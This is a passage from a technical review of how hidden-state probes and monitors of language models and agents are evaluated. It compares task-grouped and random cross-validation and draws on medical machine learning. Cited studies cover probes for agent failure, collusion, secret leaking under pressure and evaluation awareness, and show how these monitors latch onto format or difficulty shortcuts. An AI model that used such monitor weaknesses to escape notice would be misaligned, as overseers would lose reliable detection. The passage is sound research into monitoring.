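Runs that end early are missing from the lower rows, and this alone could change the figures. But among the 63,657 runs that lasted at least ten turns, within-task AUROC still rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten.

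The OpenHands runs show no such rise. From two turns to twenty, within-task AUROC stayed between 0.494 and 0.501, while pooled AUROC was about 0.66. These runs come from Qwen3-Coder-480B, a stronger model than the three Llama-3 models behind the SWE-agent runs. In the ten-domain collection, which covers 17 models, within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model but only 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest, and the correlation between within-task AUROC and capability was −0.66. The Llama-3 models fit this pattern, with 0.636 after ten turns for the smallest and 0.569 for the largest. Perhaps weaker agents more often fail in visible ways, such as repeating a command that doesn't work, while stronger ones submit a plausible but wrong fix. The models also differ in other ways, so capability may not be the cause.

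The point at which an evaluator cuts a run can leak information about its outcome. Some studies read each run at a fixed fraction of its final length, which is unknown while the run is still going. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt one such predictor and found an AUROC of 0.630 at 25% of the run, against 0.566 when they cut every run at the same turn and showed the predictor a similar amount. Final length alone gave 0.614. Task-grouped folds do not prevent this leak, and because length varies between runs of one task, it can also raise within-task AUROC.

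### Mathematics problems with many solutions

Bulut also re-created a published probe that used the first few tokens of a solution to predict whether it would be correct. A 7-billion-parameter model generated 256 solutions to each of 128 problems. With folds grouped by problem, a probe on the hidden states after only four tokens reached a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to the published 0.84. On the 22 problems with enough correct and incorrect solutions, the same probe's within-problem AUROC was 0.496, with a 95% interval from 0.466 to 0.527. Weighting by pairs gave 0.515. Neither figure differs detectably from chance, and the same was true at nine later points up to 512 tokens.

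The pooled AUROC fell quickly as the solution went on, to 0.586 after 16 tokens and about 0.55 from 32 tokens onward. A probe that detected mistakes in the reasoning should have become more accurate as the solution grew longer. Bulut attributes the drop to the prompt, which the first hidden states still largely reflect and later ones reflect less.

*Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison more broadly, with four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, three benchmarks and 32 solutions per question. A linear probe used the hidden states about 15% of the way through each solution to predict whether the final answer would be correct. None of the test questions appeared in the training data.

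| Benchmark | Across questions | Within a question |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| BBH (logical deduction) | 0.72 | 0.52 |

The figures are AUROCs averaged over the four models. Within-question AUROC was lower in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark, usually by 0.13 to 0.24. The exception was a distilled DeepSeek model on GSM8K, where it fell only from 0.63 to 0.62, so that model's probe apparently picked up something about individual solutions. Reading at 15% of the final length gives the probe some information about that length, which makes the near-chance results more convincing.

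In a further test on GSM8K, He and colleagues cut solutions short and made two of the models answer immediately. Early in the solution, almost none of 128 forced answers were correct, but a small neural network could already predict from the hidden states whether the finished solution would be correct. At that stage, the prediction can hardly depend on work the model has done.

### Signals that do distinguish runs of one task

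A within-task AUROC near 0.5 may mean that the hidden states contain no information about the individual run, or that the probe has learned to distinguish tasks instead of runs. Ordinary training minimises the error over all runs, and when tasks differ greatly in difficulty, most of the possible reduction in error comes from telling tasks apart. The trained probe may then miss a weaker signal that distinguishes runs of the same task.

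Evaluators can train a probe for the within-task comparison instead. They can subtract from each hidden state the average for its task, as Bulut did in a follow-up analysis and as *A Heckler in the Hidden State* does. They can also train on the difference between the hidden states of a successful and a failed run of the same task, which cancels anything the two share. For a linear probe, subtracting the average matters only in training, because at test time it shifts the scores of all runs of a task by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged.

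Centring made little difference in Bulut's data. Within-problem AUROC was 0.490 after four tokens, 0.556 after 32 and between 0.52 and 0.54 after that. Separate probes for each problem revealed exceptions in three of the 22, where the probe could tell correct from incorrect solutions after four tokens, with AUROCs from 0.78 to 0.92. Failures were rare in these three problems, and in two of them the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model had answered without reasoning. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also trained directly on same-task pairs, using the visible behaviour of SWE-agent, and reached only 0.547 after five turns.

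He and colleagues had more success training on pairs of solutions. Their pairwise scorers reached within-question AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.94, but they read the last phase of the solution, just before the conclusion. An ordinary probe that read the hidden state immediately before the answer reached 0.48 to 0.92. The pairwise scorers did better in ten of twelve cases, so training on pairs may well help. But they also learned from 32 solutions per question, while the ordinary probes learned from one, which could explain part of the advantage.

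The best evidence for an early signal comes from *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026). The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times for each token. It judged whether statements in logic puzzles were true, false or unknown, and the probe read the first 48 tokens of solutions that had not stated an answer by then. In 73 pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution to the same held-out question, the probe scored the correct one higher 74% of the time, an AUROC of 0.740 with a 95% interval from 0.636 to 0.831. Kirin had planned this test before generating the data. Out-of-fold scores for all 237 such pairs gave 71%.

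Difficulty cannot explain this result, because both solutions in a pair answer the same question. Across questions, the same probe had an AUROC of only 0.683, about the same as a baseline that used token probabilities and facts about the question (0.681). The puzzles all needed three or four steps of proof, so their difficulty may have varied too little to help a probe much.

Most of the signal seems to reflect how early a solution commits to an answer. The incorrect solution committed first in 185 of the 237 pairs, and the probe was right 76% of the time in those pairs, compared with 52% of the time in the other 52. This agrees with Bulut's two problems in which the failed solutions were unusually short. The information is also visible in the text, since a simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens was right in 75% of the 73 pairs.

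Kirin could not establish the effect elsewhere. The probe was right in 53% of 253 pairs on GSM8K (interval 45.0% to 61.3%) and in 57% of 102 pairs on a sibling of the model (46.2% to 67.3%). Both intervals include chance, but they do not rule out a useful signal. Early run-specific information exists for at least one model and kind of task, but for coding agents and mathematics it has so far been weak or confined to a few problems.

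### Decisions that difficulty can support

Difficulty is a legitimate signal for decisions about tasks, such as sending hard tasks to a stronger model, skipping tasks that an agent has almost no chance of solving, or having a person check the answers to difficult questions. Pooled AUROC under task-grouped folds suits these uses as long as the tasks in the evaluation resemble future ones. The probe should also beat a question-only baseline, which often takes less compute to run.

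Stopping a run is different. In the Django example, a monitor that stops every run scoring above 0.5 would stop all ten attempts at the hard task, including the one that would have succeeded, and would let the failing attempt at the easy task continue. Restarting the hard task would not help, because the new run would have the same 90% chance of failure. If the aim is to spend the tokens on other tasks, never starting the hard task would save more of them.

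Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared these uses by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget and counting the different tasks solved. With Qwen and a budget of 2 million tokens, taking the tasks in turn solved 53.0 of the 500 on average. Choosing tasks by their estimated chance of success per token, with another model's results as the starting estimate, solved 162.0. A policy given the true success rates solved 172.9.

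Stopping runs was much less useful than choosing tasks by difficulty. On 250 held-out tasks with Laguna-XS.2, a policy that relied only on a monitor after five turns solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than the difficulty-based policy, depending on the budget, and did no better than taking tasks in turn. Adding the monitor to the difficulty-based policy lowered the number of tasks solved by 0.6 to 4.2, though every interval included zero. In simulations with monitors of different quality, stopping began to help only at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens and 0.93 with 5 million. For the OpenHands runs, even a perfect monitor did not help at budgets from 2 to 10 million tokens.

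These thresholds are specific to particular budgets and collections. All the policies that took cost into account also knew each task's average cost in advance, which a company facing new tasks would not. The transferred estimates can also be misleading. On OpenHands, a policy solved 46.1 tasks when it started from another collection's results and 52.5 when it started with no information.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite another system, FailFast–RestartSmart, which cut token use on coding tasks by 14.6 to 20.4% by stopping runs. It raises no alarms in the first 20 steps, uses intermediate test results among its inputs, and includes pairs of runs of the same task in its training, all of which should help it find run-specific signal. But saving tokens does not by itself show that a monitor has found such signal, because stopping every attempt at a hard task also saves tokens.

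Difficulty that only becomes apparent during a run can also justify stopping and moving to another task, for example when an agent opens a codebase and finds no working tests. All attempts at that task would meet the same obstacle, so detecting it would not raise a monitor's within-task AUROC. A question-only baseline would not detect the obstacle either, so the gain in pooled AUROC over that baseline is the better test of whether a monitor detects such difficulties.

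## Holding out whole scenarios, datasets and formats

Task-grouped folds keep all runs of a task on one side of the split, but tasks on opposite sides can still share a scenario, template or source dataset. A probe can rely on what these tasks have in common, but that helps on future tasks only if they come from the same sources. Coarser groupings, such as by scenario or dataset, are therefore harder tests.

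### Levels of grouping in one dataset

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) studies how language models assign responsibility and blame, using a moral judgement benchmark with an unusually clear set of levels. One of the benchmark's two subsets, Vignette, consists of short invented stories in which two or three people contribute to an accident. In one story, a general orders an artillery strike and lets a platoon leader choose the building. The platoon leader and a soldier both know that workers are inside, but the strike goes ahead. Linear probes read the hidden state from which the model states its judgement of one person. They predict five properties of that person, including whether they acted freely and whether they had a duty to prevent the harm.

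The table counts Vignette's units in one language, before the researchers dropped the questions on which their two annotators disagreed.

| Unit kept together | Number | What training and test data can still share |
|---|---|---|
| One person in one story | 1,336 | The story, with a question about someone else in it |
| Story | 472 | The template, with other names and wording |
| Template | 11 | The setting, because company and laboratory accidents occur in several templates |
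| Type of scenario | 8 | The relation between the people, such as a chain of command |
| Relation | 3 | The style and construction of the stories |
| Subset | 2, counting real stories from Reddit | The definitions of the five properties |

Yu and colleagues hold out one type of scenario at a time. In all 11 templates, a person's role determines two of the five properties: whether they act freely and whether they have a duty to prevent harm. For example, the parent in the family template always has a duty to supervise the child. The templates have only 30 roles in total, so if the folds were grouped more finely, by story, a probe could recognise a role from other versions of the same template and recall its label.

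When one type of scenario is held out, the training data still includes the same relation between people in other scenarios. For example, a probe can learn from stories about a gunman that subordinates act under orders, then apply this to the held-out military strike. Holding out whole relations would be a harder test, but 960 of the 1,336 examples fall into one category, in which the people aren't responsible for each other's conduct. Holding out that category would leave only 28% of the data for training.

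Coarse groups also tend to differ in size. The eight types range from 32 examples of family accidents to 328 of company accidents, and a plain average over folds gives both the same weight.

### New scenario types, or more stories from the same source

The benchmark's other subset, Reality, contains conflicts that Reddit users described and a language model rewrote. Yu and colleagues split it into ten random folds. Each story has one target person, so these folds hold out whole stories if each probe trains on only one kind of question, responsibility or blame. If a probe trains on both kinds, one of a story's two questions could be in the training set and the other, with an identical label, in the test set.

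The Vignette results can therefore support a claim about new accident settings written by the same researchers, and the Reality results can support a claim about further stories from the same forum. The paper's main plots pool the held-out predictions from both subsets, so they cannot support either claim separately. In the three larger models, the pooled balanced accuracy approaches 90% for intention and for the duty to prevent harm. Vignette supplied 61% of the questions before filtering. If that share held after filtering, a pooled figure of 88% could come from 82% on Vignette's new accident settings and 97% on Reality, ignoring differences in label balance.

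Yu and colleagues also trained a classifier on short character sequences from each story's text, using the same folds. In the three larger models, the hidden-state probes beat it at most layers. However, the probes had more information, because they used the hidden state after the model had written out its reasoning, which the text classifier's input did not include.

### Scenario hold-out for agents

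Small drops under scenario hold-out are hard to interpret. One example is a probe for collusion in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The data are 200 prompts that give the model a role on a committee. Each of 50 scenarios has two prompts that tell the model to act honestly and two that tell it to collude. Across nine layers, the probe's AUROC ranges from 0.61 to 0.66 under stratified folds and from 0.55 to 0.625 when each fold holds out one scenario. AUROC is lower under scenario hold-out at eight of the nine layers, and the average change is −0.033.

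Scenario recognition is an unlikely cause of the drop, because every scenario has both labels equally often, as in the balanced designs described earlier. The two estimates also measure different things, since the stratified figure pools comparisons between prompts from all scenarios, while the hold-out figure averages 50 AUROCs, each based on only four pairs. These 50 values have a standard deviation of about 0.34, so their mean has a standard error of about 0.05. The drop is therefore compatible with grouping having no effect.

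*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) found slightly higher scores with scenarios held out. One agent holds a secret, such as a token for deploying software, and is told not to share it. Another agent presses it to reveal the secret over up to 20 rounds. Before each call to the model, a linear probe reads the hidden state at the last prompt token and predicts whether that call will leak the secret. Each of the six scenarios has a different secret. The table gives AUROCs with 95% intervals.

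| Model | One scenario held out | Scenarios mixed across folds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.96 (0.93 to 0.98) | 0.93 (0.89 to 0.97) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.91 (0.87 to 0.94) | 0.88 (0.84 to 0.92) |

Both splits keep related runs (such as reruns that branch from a shared history) together, so the right-hand column does not come from an ordinary random split. For Qwen3-32B, the share of runs that leak varies from 33% to 51% between scenarios. Learning these differences does not raise a probe's AUROC, because Raghav's AUROC compares only calls from the same scenario and round.

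One disadvantage of mixing the scenarios is that it spreads the calls from each scenario over five probes, whose scores may differ in scale. With scenario hold-out, a single probe scores all the calls from a scenario. Raghav gives this as the reason for using hold-out as the main evaluation.

All six scenarios share one template, so holding out scenarios is a less demanding test than it may seem. In each, the agent reads a file, writes a status report and follows a rule worded in much the same way. For Qwen3-32B, a classifier that used only the words of the latest message reached an AUROC of 0.93 on held-out scenarios. The confidence intervals come from resampling groups of related runs, so they do not measure how much the results depend on these particular scenarios.

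Changing the rule had a much larger effect than changing the scenario. In new runs of a familiar scenario, Raghav allowed the agent to share the secret and removed a warning about the consequences. The probe's AUROC for detecting the call that shared the secret was 0.42 (0.26 to 0.57), compared with 0.97 under the original rule. Part of the drop is due to timing. The probe responds most strongly just after the agent reads the secret, and calls that shared it with permission followed a read less often. Holding out scenarios could not have revealed this weakness, because the agent was told to keep the secret in all six scenarios.

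### When each label comes from one dataset

If each label comes from a single dataset, no choice of folds can show whether a probe detects the label or the dataset. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) deliberately built such a case to test claims that language models represent different kinds of reasoning differently. They took 250 questions each from LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction (inferring the best explanation). In five-fold stratified cross-validation, a linear probe at layer 32 of Qwen3-14B's 40 layers predicted the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

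Task-identity leakage cannot explain this accuracy, because no question has repeated runs. But a probe that only recognised the benchmark would be equally accurate. Holding out a benchmark does not show whether the probe is doing this, because it removes every training example with one of the labels, as holding out speakers would have done for speaker identification in the audio study.

In one of several controls, Sahoo and colleagues trained a probe to predict the benchmark. It also reached 100%, as it had to, because both sets of labels divide the questions identically. They then dropped αNLI, whose questions have two answer options instead of four. The probe still separated the other two benchmarks almost perfectly, so it must have been able to use other differences, such as topic or vocabulary.

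In another control, a classifier given only the number of answer options should reach about 67%, because only αNLI has two options and a guess between the other two benchmarks is right half the time. Sahoo and colleagues report 33.3%, which is chance level, so something probably went wrong in the test. They nevertheless take the result as confirmation that the number of options is easy to exploit.

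Their main control removes format information from the hidden states. They use ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, to predict each hidden state from the benchmark's name, the number of options and the response length. They subtract the prediction and train a new probe on what remains. The new probe is about 33.5% accurate, and they conclude that format explains all of the original separation.

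The probe would have fallen to about chance whatever had caused the separation. Including the benchmark's name makes the regression subtract nearly the whole average hidden state of each benchmark, and each benchmark is also a label. To see what this does to a logistic probe, consider two labels and the earlier condition on its weights,

w = (1/λ) Σ (y_i − p_i) h_i.

Suppose the probe ignores the hidden states, so that w = 0 and every p_i equals p, the share of positive examples. For n examples, the sum on the right is then

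n p(1 − p) × (average positive hidden state − average negative hidden state).

If the two averages are equal, the sum is zero and w = 0 satisfies the condition. The penalised problem has only one solution, so the best probe's output does not depend on the hidden states. The same argument works for three labels.

The regression would also remove a genuine representation of reasoning. If deduction shifted the hidden state in a particular direction, the regression would subtract that shift along with the effects of LogiQA's vocabulary and style, because all the deductive questions come from LogiQA. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the regression may remove genuine signal, and suggest subtracting only the effects of option count and response length.

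Two further experiments did not use the probe's accuracy. In one, Sahoo and colleagues compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three kinds. The closest description was that of the intended kind for 42.5% of questions, against 33.3% by chance. They call this only slightly above chance, but with 750 questions the difference would be about five standard errors.

In the other experiment, they added the difference between two benchmarks' average hidden states to the model's hidden states as it answered questions it had previously got wrong. Accuracy on these questions reached 40.0%, against 31.7% for random directions of the same size. There were at most 15 questions, so the gap is about one answer. The study gives good reason to distrust the perfect score, but leaves open whether the model represents kinds of reasoning differently.

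Better data could separate the two explanations. Sahoo and colleagues suggest labelling several kinds of reasoning within one benchmark, so that the benchmark no longer predicts the label. Researchers could also collect two benchmarks for each kind of reasoning, train the probe on one from each pair and test it on the other. A probe that had learned only features specific to the training benchmarks would then do badly.

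### Shortcuts that several datasets share

Even a successful test on new datasets can mislead if the same shortcut works in all of them. *The Illusion of Intent* examines probes that detect malicious requests to AI agents. These probes often score almost perfectly across datasets, but removing highly predictive words reduced AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10 in several language models. Malicious requests in different datasets may use similar vocabulary, so holding out a dataset does not remove the cue.

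An AUROC below 0.10 means these probes ranked harmless requests above malicious ones more than 90% of the time. Losing the signal would have put the AUROC near 0.50, so the edited requests must still have differed in some systematic way that the probes linked to the wrong label.

Crossing the label with the suspected shortcut gives a more direct test. Suppose researchers want to know whether a probe detects that a model is being tested, but all their test questions are multiple-choice and all their ordinary requests are free-form. They could add the two missing combinations:

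| | Multiple-choice | Free-form |
|---|---|---|
| Test question | A | B |
| Ordinary request | C | D |

After training a probe to distinguish A from D, researchers can test it on B versus C. A probe that detects testing should score B higher, while one that responds to the format should score C higher, giving an AUROC near 0.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* tests probes for evaluation awareness using a two-by-two matrix of datasets and rewritten prompts. The probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured formats typical of benchmarks and failed to generalise across free-form prompts, whatever their linguistic style. The design only partly controls for format and genre, so the results give more reason to doubt the probes as evidence than to doubt that models can recognise tests.

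### Leakage and distribution shift

A fall in accuracy on a new scenario or dataset can come from leakage in the original estimate or from distribution shift. Leakage makes the estimate too high even for new tasks of the same kind. Under distribution shift, the estimate may be correct for those tasks, but the new data differ in a way that makes the probe less accurate. For example, the model may encode failure elsewhere in its hidden states.

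Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, both with a standard deviation of 1. In dataset A, failure raises the first number by 1.5 on average and leaves the second unchanged. In dataset B, it raises only the second. With plenty of training data, and no task in both the training and test sets, linear probes would have these AUROCs:

| Training data | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
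| A | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| A and B equally | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The probe trained on A predicts failure on new tasks from A, and task-grouped folds would correctly estimate its AUROC there at 0.86. It fails on B because it gives the second number no weight. A probe trained on both datasets uses both numbers. It works on either dataset, but less well than a probe trained on that dataset alone, because on each dataset one of its two inputs is noise.

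Differences in failure rates can also cause a fall in AUROC. If 20% of runs fail in one dataset and 80% in another of equal size, a probe that detects only which dataset a run came from has a pooled AUROC of 0.80. Task-grouped folds don't remove this advantage, or the similar one from detecting repositories, but it disappears when the test data come from a single new dataset. Evaluators can remove it beforehand by computing AUROC within each dataset, much as Raghav does within each scenario and round.

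To find out why a probe does badly on a new dataset, an evaluator can train another probe on that dataset and test it with task-grouped folds. If the new probe does well, the model's hidden states on that dataset contain a usable signal, and the old probe learned something that did not carry over. If the new probe also does badly, the signal may be absent, or the dataset may have too few tasks to learn from. Training a probe on both datasets then shows whether a single probe can work on both.

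Fixing leakage requires a new evaluation but may not require changing the probe. Handling shift requires more varied training data, a separate probe for each kind of task, or using the probe only on the kinds of task in its training data.

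## The same comparison in medicine and other machine learning

Medical researchers often have many records from each patient, for example from a wearable sensor, and a patient's diagnosis is usually the same in all of them. They call a random split "record-wise" and one that keeps each patient's records together "subject-wise".

### The case for holding out whole people

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, argued that record-wise cross-validation exaggerates how well a classifier will diagnose new patients. In their example, two healthy people always walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease at 0.6 and 0.2. Under record-wise folds, a flexible classifier can learn which diagnosis goes with each speed and get every record right. Under subject-wise folds, it is right about half the time.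 A linear classifier could not get every record right from speed alone, even under record-wise folds, because no single threshold is right for more than three of the four people. With three measurements per person it generally could, for the reason given earlier.

Saeb and colleagues then compared the two splits on smartphone recordings of 30 people doing six activities, such as walking, sitting and climbing stairs. Each of the 10,299 records describes 2.56 seconds of movement in 561 numbers, which a random forest used to predict the activity. The error was about 2% under record-wise folds, whether the data came from two people or 30. Under subject-wise folds, it fell from 27% when the classifier trained on one person to 9% with 15 people and 7% with 29.

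These data are an exception to the earlier rule that leakage needs groups with different outcome rates. Everyone did all six activities, so knowing who produced a record does not reveal the label, but the record-wise training set contains other records of the same person doing the same activity. Repeated runs of a task could leak in the same way. If several runs make the same mistake, their later hidden states may be nearly alike, and training on one would help a probe score the others, even if all tasks failed equally often.

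A simulation allowed Saeb and colleagues to compare both estimates with the true error. Apart from a small term common to everyone, the value of a feature in one record was

a × (disease effect) + b × (personal offset) + c × (variation between records),

where the disease effect is 1 for patients and −1 for healthy people, and the other two terms are random with a standard deviation of 1. There were ten features, 100 records per person and 4 to 32 people, with a = 0.5. When the researchers tested the trained classifiers on ten newly simulated people, the error was close to the subject-wise estimate and far above the record-wise one.

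An extreme setting, b = 2 and c = 0, shows why. All records of a person are then identical, so a classifier that has seen the person can be right every time. For a new person, it can do no better than average the ten features. The average is 0.5 or −0.5, depending on the diagnosis, plus an offset with a standard deviation of 2/√10 = 0.63, so even an ideal classifier misdiagnoses 21% of new people. In the simulation, the gap between the splits narrowed as the number of people grew, which Saeb and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of telling many people apart.

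They also reviewed 62 papers that predicted clinical outcomes from phones or wearable sensors, and 28 of them (45%) used record-wise folds. Among the 47 papers with usable figures, the median error was 5.6% for record-wise studies and 13.0% for subject-wise ones. The papers cover different diseases and devices, so this difference can't be attributed to the split alone.

### The objection to subject-wise folds

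Two reviewers of the paper, Max Little and Gaël Varoquaux, each published their views alongside a reply from Saeb's group in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al.* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017). Little agreed that classifiers can learn to recognise people but denied that subject-wise folds solve the problem.

His main argument concerns the assumption that training and test data are independent and follow the same distribution. If every record is an independent draw from a mixture of clusters, one for each person, a random split satisfies this assumption, while a split by person gives the two sets different distributions. As evidence, Little used voice recordings from people with Parkinson's disease. For the feature he plotted, the distribution of each person's values differed significantly from everyone else's. But successive values from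 the same person were almost uncorrelated, with a mean absolute correlation of 0.06 across features.

Repeated runs may fit this model better than patients' records do, because attempts at a task are usually sampled separately from the same model and prompt. The earlier example with 100 tasks fits it exactly, since its runs were independent given their task. Even so, the random split showed an accuracy of 0.90 for a probe that could only guess on new tasks. Independence given the task is not enough to justify a random split, because one failure on an unfamiliar task is evidence that other runs of that task will fail too.

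The correlation that Little measured cannot capture this kind of dependence, because it reflects only variation around each person's own average. In Saeb and colleagues' model with b = 2 and c = 1, one person's successive records are uncorrelated around that person's average. But across people with the same diagnosis, two records from one person have a correlation of 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

Little found that every person's distribution differs from the others'. If the classifier will be used on new patients, this is a reason to use subject-wise folds, because the new patients will differ from the training patients too. Saeb and colleagues made a similar argument in reply. If a study recruits people at random from the target population, a person held out of training is equivalent to someone who never took part. Little's argument holds for a classifier that will be used on new records from the same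 people.

He also warned that leaving out a person may remove a pattern that nobody else in the data shows, so that the classifier does worse than one trained on everybody. The activity data give a rough idea of how much accuracy a classifier loses when it trains on fewer groups. Going from 15 to 29 training people lowered the error from 9% to 7%. Training on all 30 would add only one person, which can hardly explain the remaining gap between 7% and the record-wise error of 2%. The simulation doesn't measure this loss, because its true error is that of the same classifiers, trained on half of the people.

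Little's third point is that subject-wise folds leave other confounds in place. If all the healthy participants are younger than the patients, a classifier can diagnose by age and still do well on held-out people. A failure probe that detects only task difficulty passes task-grouped cross-validation for the same reason. Varoquaux describes how one study that predicted age from brain scans checked for such a confound. Older people move more in the scanner, which affects the images, so the researchers also tested their predictions on a subset in which age and movement were uncorrelated. An evaluator could similarly test a failure probe on runs chosen so that length and failure are uncorrelated.

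### How the intended use decides

Varoquaux concluded that when the application is clear, the intended use should determine the split. Saeb and colleagues likewise distinguish diagnosis of new patients, which needs subject-wise folds, from prognosis for a known patient, where the training data should include that patient's past. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) recommends deciding what will be new when the model is used before choosing the number of folds or repetitions. Repeating a record-wise split many times makes the estimate more stable, but it still estimates performance on people already in the training data.

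A random split is not ideal even for prognosis, because it can train the classifier on a patient's later records and test it on earlier ones. Saeb and colleagues recommend splitting by time instead. The company that runs its coding agent on the same 500 problems every night should therefore train its probe on earlier nights and test it on later ones, especially if the agent changes in between. Roth measured the effect of ignoring time on 14 tabular datasets with real timestamps. With training sets of equal size, random folds gave an AUROC 0.023 higher on average than chronological folds, although random folds scored higher in only 57% of the datasets.

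Grouped estimates are too low for a user who will see both known and new tasks. Suppose a probe's accuracy is 0.90 on new runs of known tasks and 0.75 on new tasks. If 30% of future runs belong to known tasks, the expected accuracy is 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.795. AUROC cannot be averaged this way, because it also compares runs of known tasks with runs of new ones.

Scores from grouped splits can also be too low if the held-out tasks differ more from the training tasks than future tasks will. In *Refnd*, a method for splitting biochemical data by similarity, Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026) suggest sampling the data the model will meet in use and measuring how far each example is from its nearest neighbour in the training set. The similarity threshold for grouping is then set so that test examples are about equally far from the training data. For a monitor, this would mean comparing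 live prompts with the training prompts. If users often send close variants of old requests, folds that separate all similar tasks would make the test too hard.

### Recent measurements

Two recent studies resemble probing because they train small models on the output of a frozen network. Albzour (2026), in *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models*, used 10,661 images of blood cells from 73 people to detect leukaemia. An image network turned each cell into 1,280 numbers, which were classified by either boosted decision trees (LightGBM) or a nonlinear support vector machine. Lavertu and colleagues used a protein model that represents each peptide, a short chain of amino acids, by 960 numbers. A linear model and a small neural network used these numbers to predict how strongly the peptide acts against the bacterium *E. coli*. Their grouped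 split kept families of similar peptides together, and both splits had training sets of the same size.

In a paper on *bioLeak*, a software package for detecting leakage, Korkmaz (2026) predicted three-year survival from gene activity in 2,015 ovarian cancer samples. Each of the 14 groups is a whole study, so the comparison is closer to holding out datasets than to holding out tasks.

Roth's collection of 2,047 datasets provides much less evidence about grouping than its size suggests, because only one was used to test it. That test grouped clicks on advertisements by advertisement. Public datasets usually lack the identifiers needed for such a test, and Roth expects larger effects in data on patients or customers.

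| Comparison | Unit kept together | Measure | Random | Grouped | Random minus grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeb and colleagues, 30 people, 30 folds | Person | Accuracy | about 0.98 | about 0.93 | about +0.05 |
| Albzour, LightGBM | Person | AUROC | 0.920 | 0.880 | +0.039 |
| Albzour, support vector machine | Person | AUROC | 0.916 | 0.878 | +0.039 |
| Korkmaz, ovarian cancer | Study | AUROC | 0.717 | 0.682 | +0.035 |
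| Roth, clicks | Advertisement | AUROC | – | – | +0.01 |
| Lavertu and colleagues, linear | Peptide family | Correlation | 0.599 | 0.516 | +0.083 |
| Lavertu and colleagues, neural network | Peptide family | Correlation | 0.664 | 0.505 | +0.159 |

The differences for Albzour are as published and do not quite match those calculated from the rounded scores. For the peptides, a separate table in the paper gives differences of 0.103 and 0.176, which are larger than the average scores imply.

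The AUROC of both classifiers in the leukaemia study fell far more on a separate test set than it had when grouped splits replaced random ones. On images from 28 further people, LightGBM scored 0.744 and the support vector machine 0.781, 0.136 and 0.097 below their grouped estimates. With so few people, chance may explain part of the drop, but the grouped estimates were clearly not too low for this test set. Albzour suspects that networks trained end to end on the images would show more leakage than classifiers on frozen features, but did not test this.

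In the peptide study, the split also affects which model looks better. The neural network leads by 0.065 under the random split. When families are held out, the linear model leads by 0.011, which is well within the variation between splits. The linear model's score drops less, consistent with the earlier evidence that linear probes memorise less than small neural networks, but the drop is still substantial.

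Lavertu and colleagues also broke down the results of one random split by how similar each test peptide was to the training peptides, which requires no retraining. The linear model reached a correlation of 0.631 on the 1,494 test peptides that were at least 80% identical to a training peptide, and 0.448 on the 231 that were at most 50% identical to any. The overall score therefore mostly reflected performance on near-copies. Unusual peptides may also be harder to predict for other reasons.

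The ovarian cancer study reports a much larger total gap of 0.200, between an AUROC of 0.610 in a careful analysis and 0.810 in a leaky one. Korkmaz attributes 0.072 of it to feature selection, 0.035 to the split, and 0.093 to three predictors built to leak, one of which was the outcome itself with noise added. These shares depend on the order in which the changes were made. The 0.072 is not an overstatement, because the careful analysis kept only 100 genes per fold, and a classifier with all 2,000 also did better on held-out studies. The 0.035 may include more than leakage, since detecting which studies had poorer survival improves a classifier's score only with random folds.

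### From patients to tasks

A diagnostic classifier that recognises a patient can be right every time if all of that patient's records have the same diagnosis. This kind of leakage has less room to inflate a failure probe's score, because runs of the same task often end differently and recognising the task is then not enough to predict the outcome.

The reply by Saeb and colleagues relies on random recruitment, but benchmark tasks are rarely a random sample. Benchmark designers choose them, for example because an automatic test can check the answer. Task-grouped folds therefore estimate accuracy on further tasks chosen the same way, which may be easier or harder for the probe than real users' requests. Medical samples can have this problem too, as the drop on Albzour's 28 additional people may illustrate.

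Probes also have far more dimensions than many clinical classifiers. In Saeb and colleagues' simulation, the gap narrowed with only 32 people, but each person had just ten features. A linear probe can memorise thousands of tasks, so adding a few hundred may do little to prevent this. The leukaemia and peptide studies, with about 1,000 dimensions, are closer to probes in this respect, but neither has anything like the ten nearly identical vectors taken from the end of the prompt in ten attempts at one task.

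## Confidence intervals and how to report the two estimates

A grouped AUROC of 0.71 measured on 100 tasks would be somewhat different on another 100 tasks, and so would the random-split estimate. A confidence interval shows how much each estimate could vary. Its width depends on whether the evaluator treats the tasks, the runs, or only the fold assignments as random.

### What could have turned out differently

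| Source of uncertainty | How to measure it | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the dataset | Resample whole tasks | More tasks |
| How the runs of each task happened to go | Resample runs within each task | More runs per task |
| How the runs or tasks fell into folds | Repeat with new random seeds | Averaging over more seeds |

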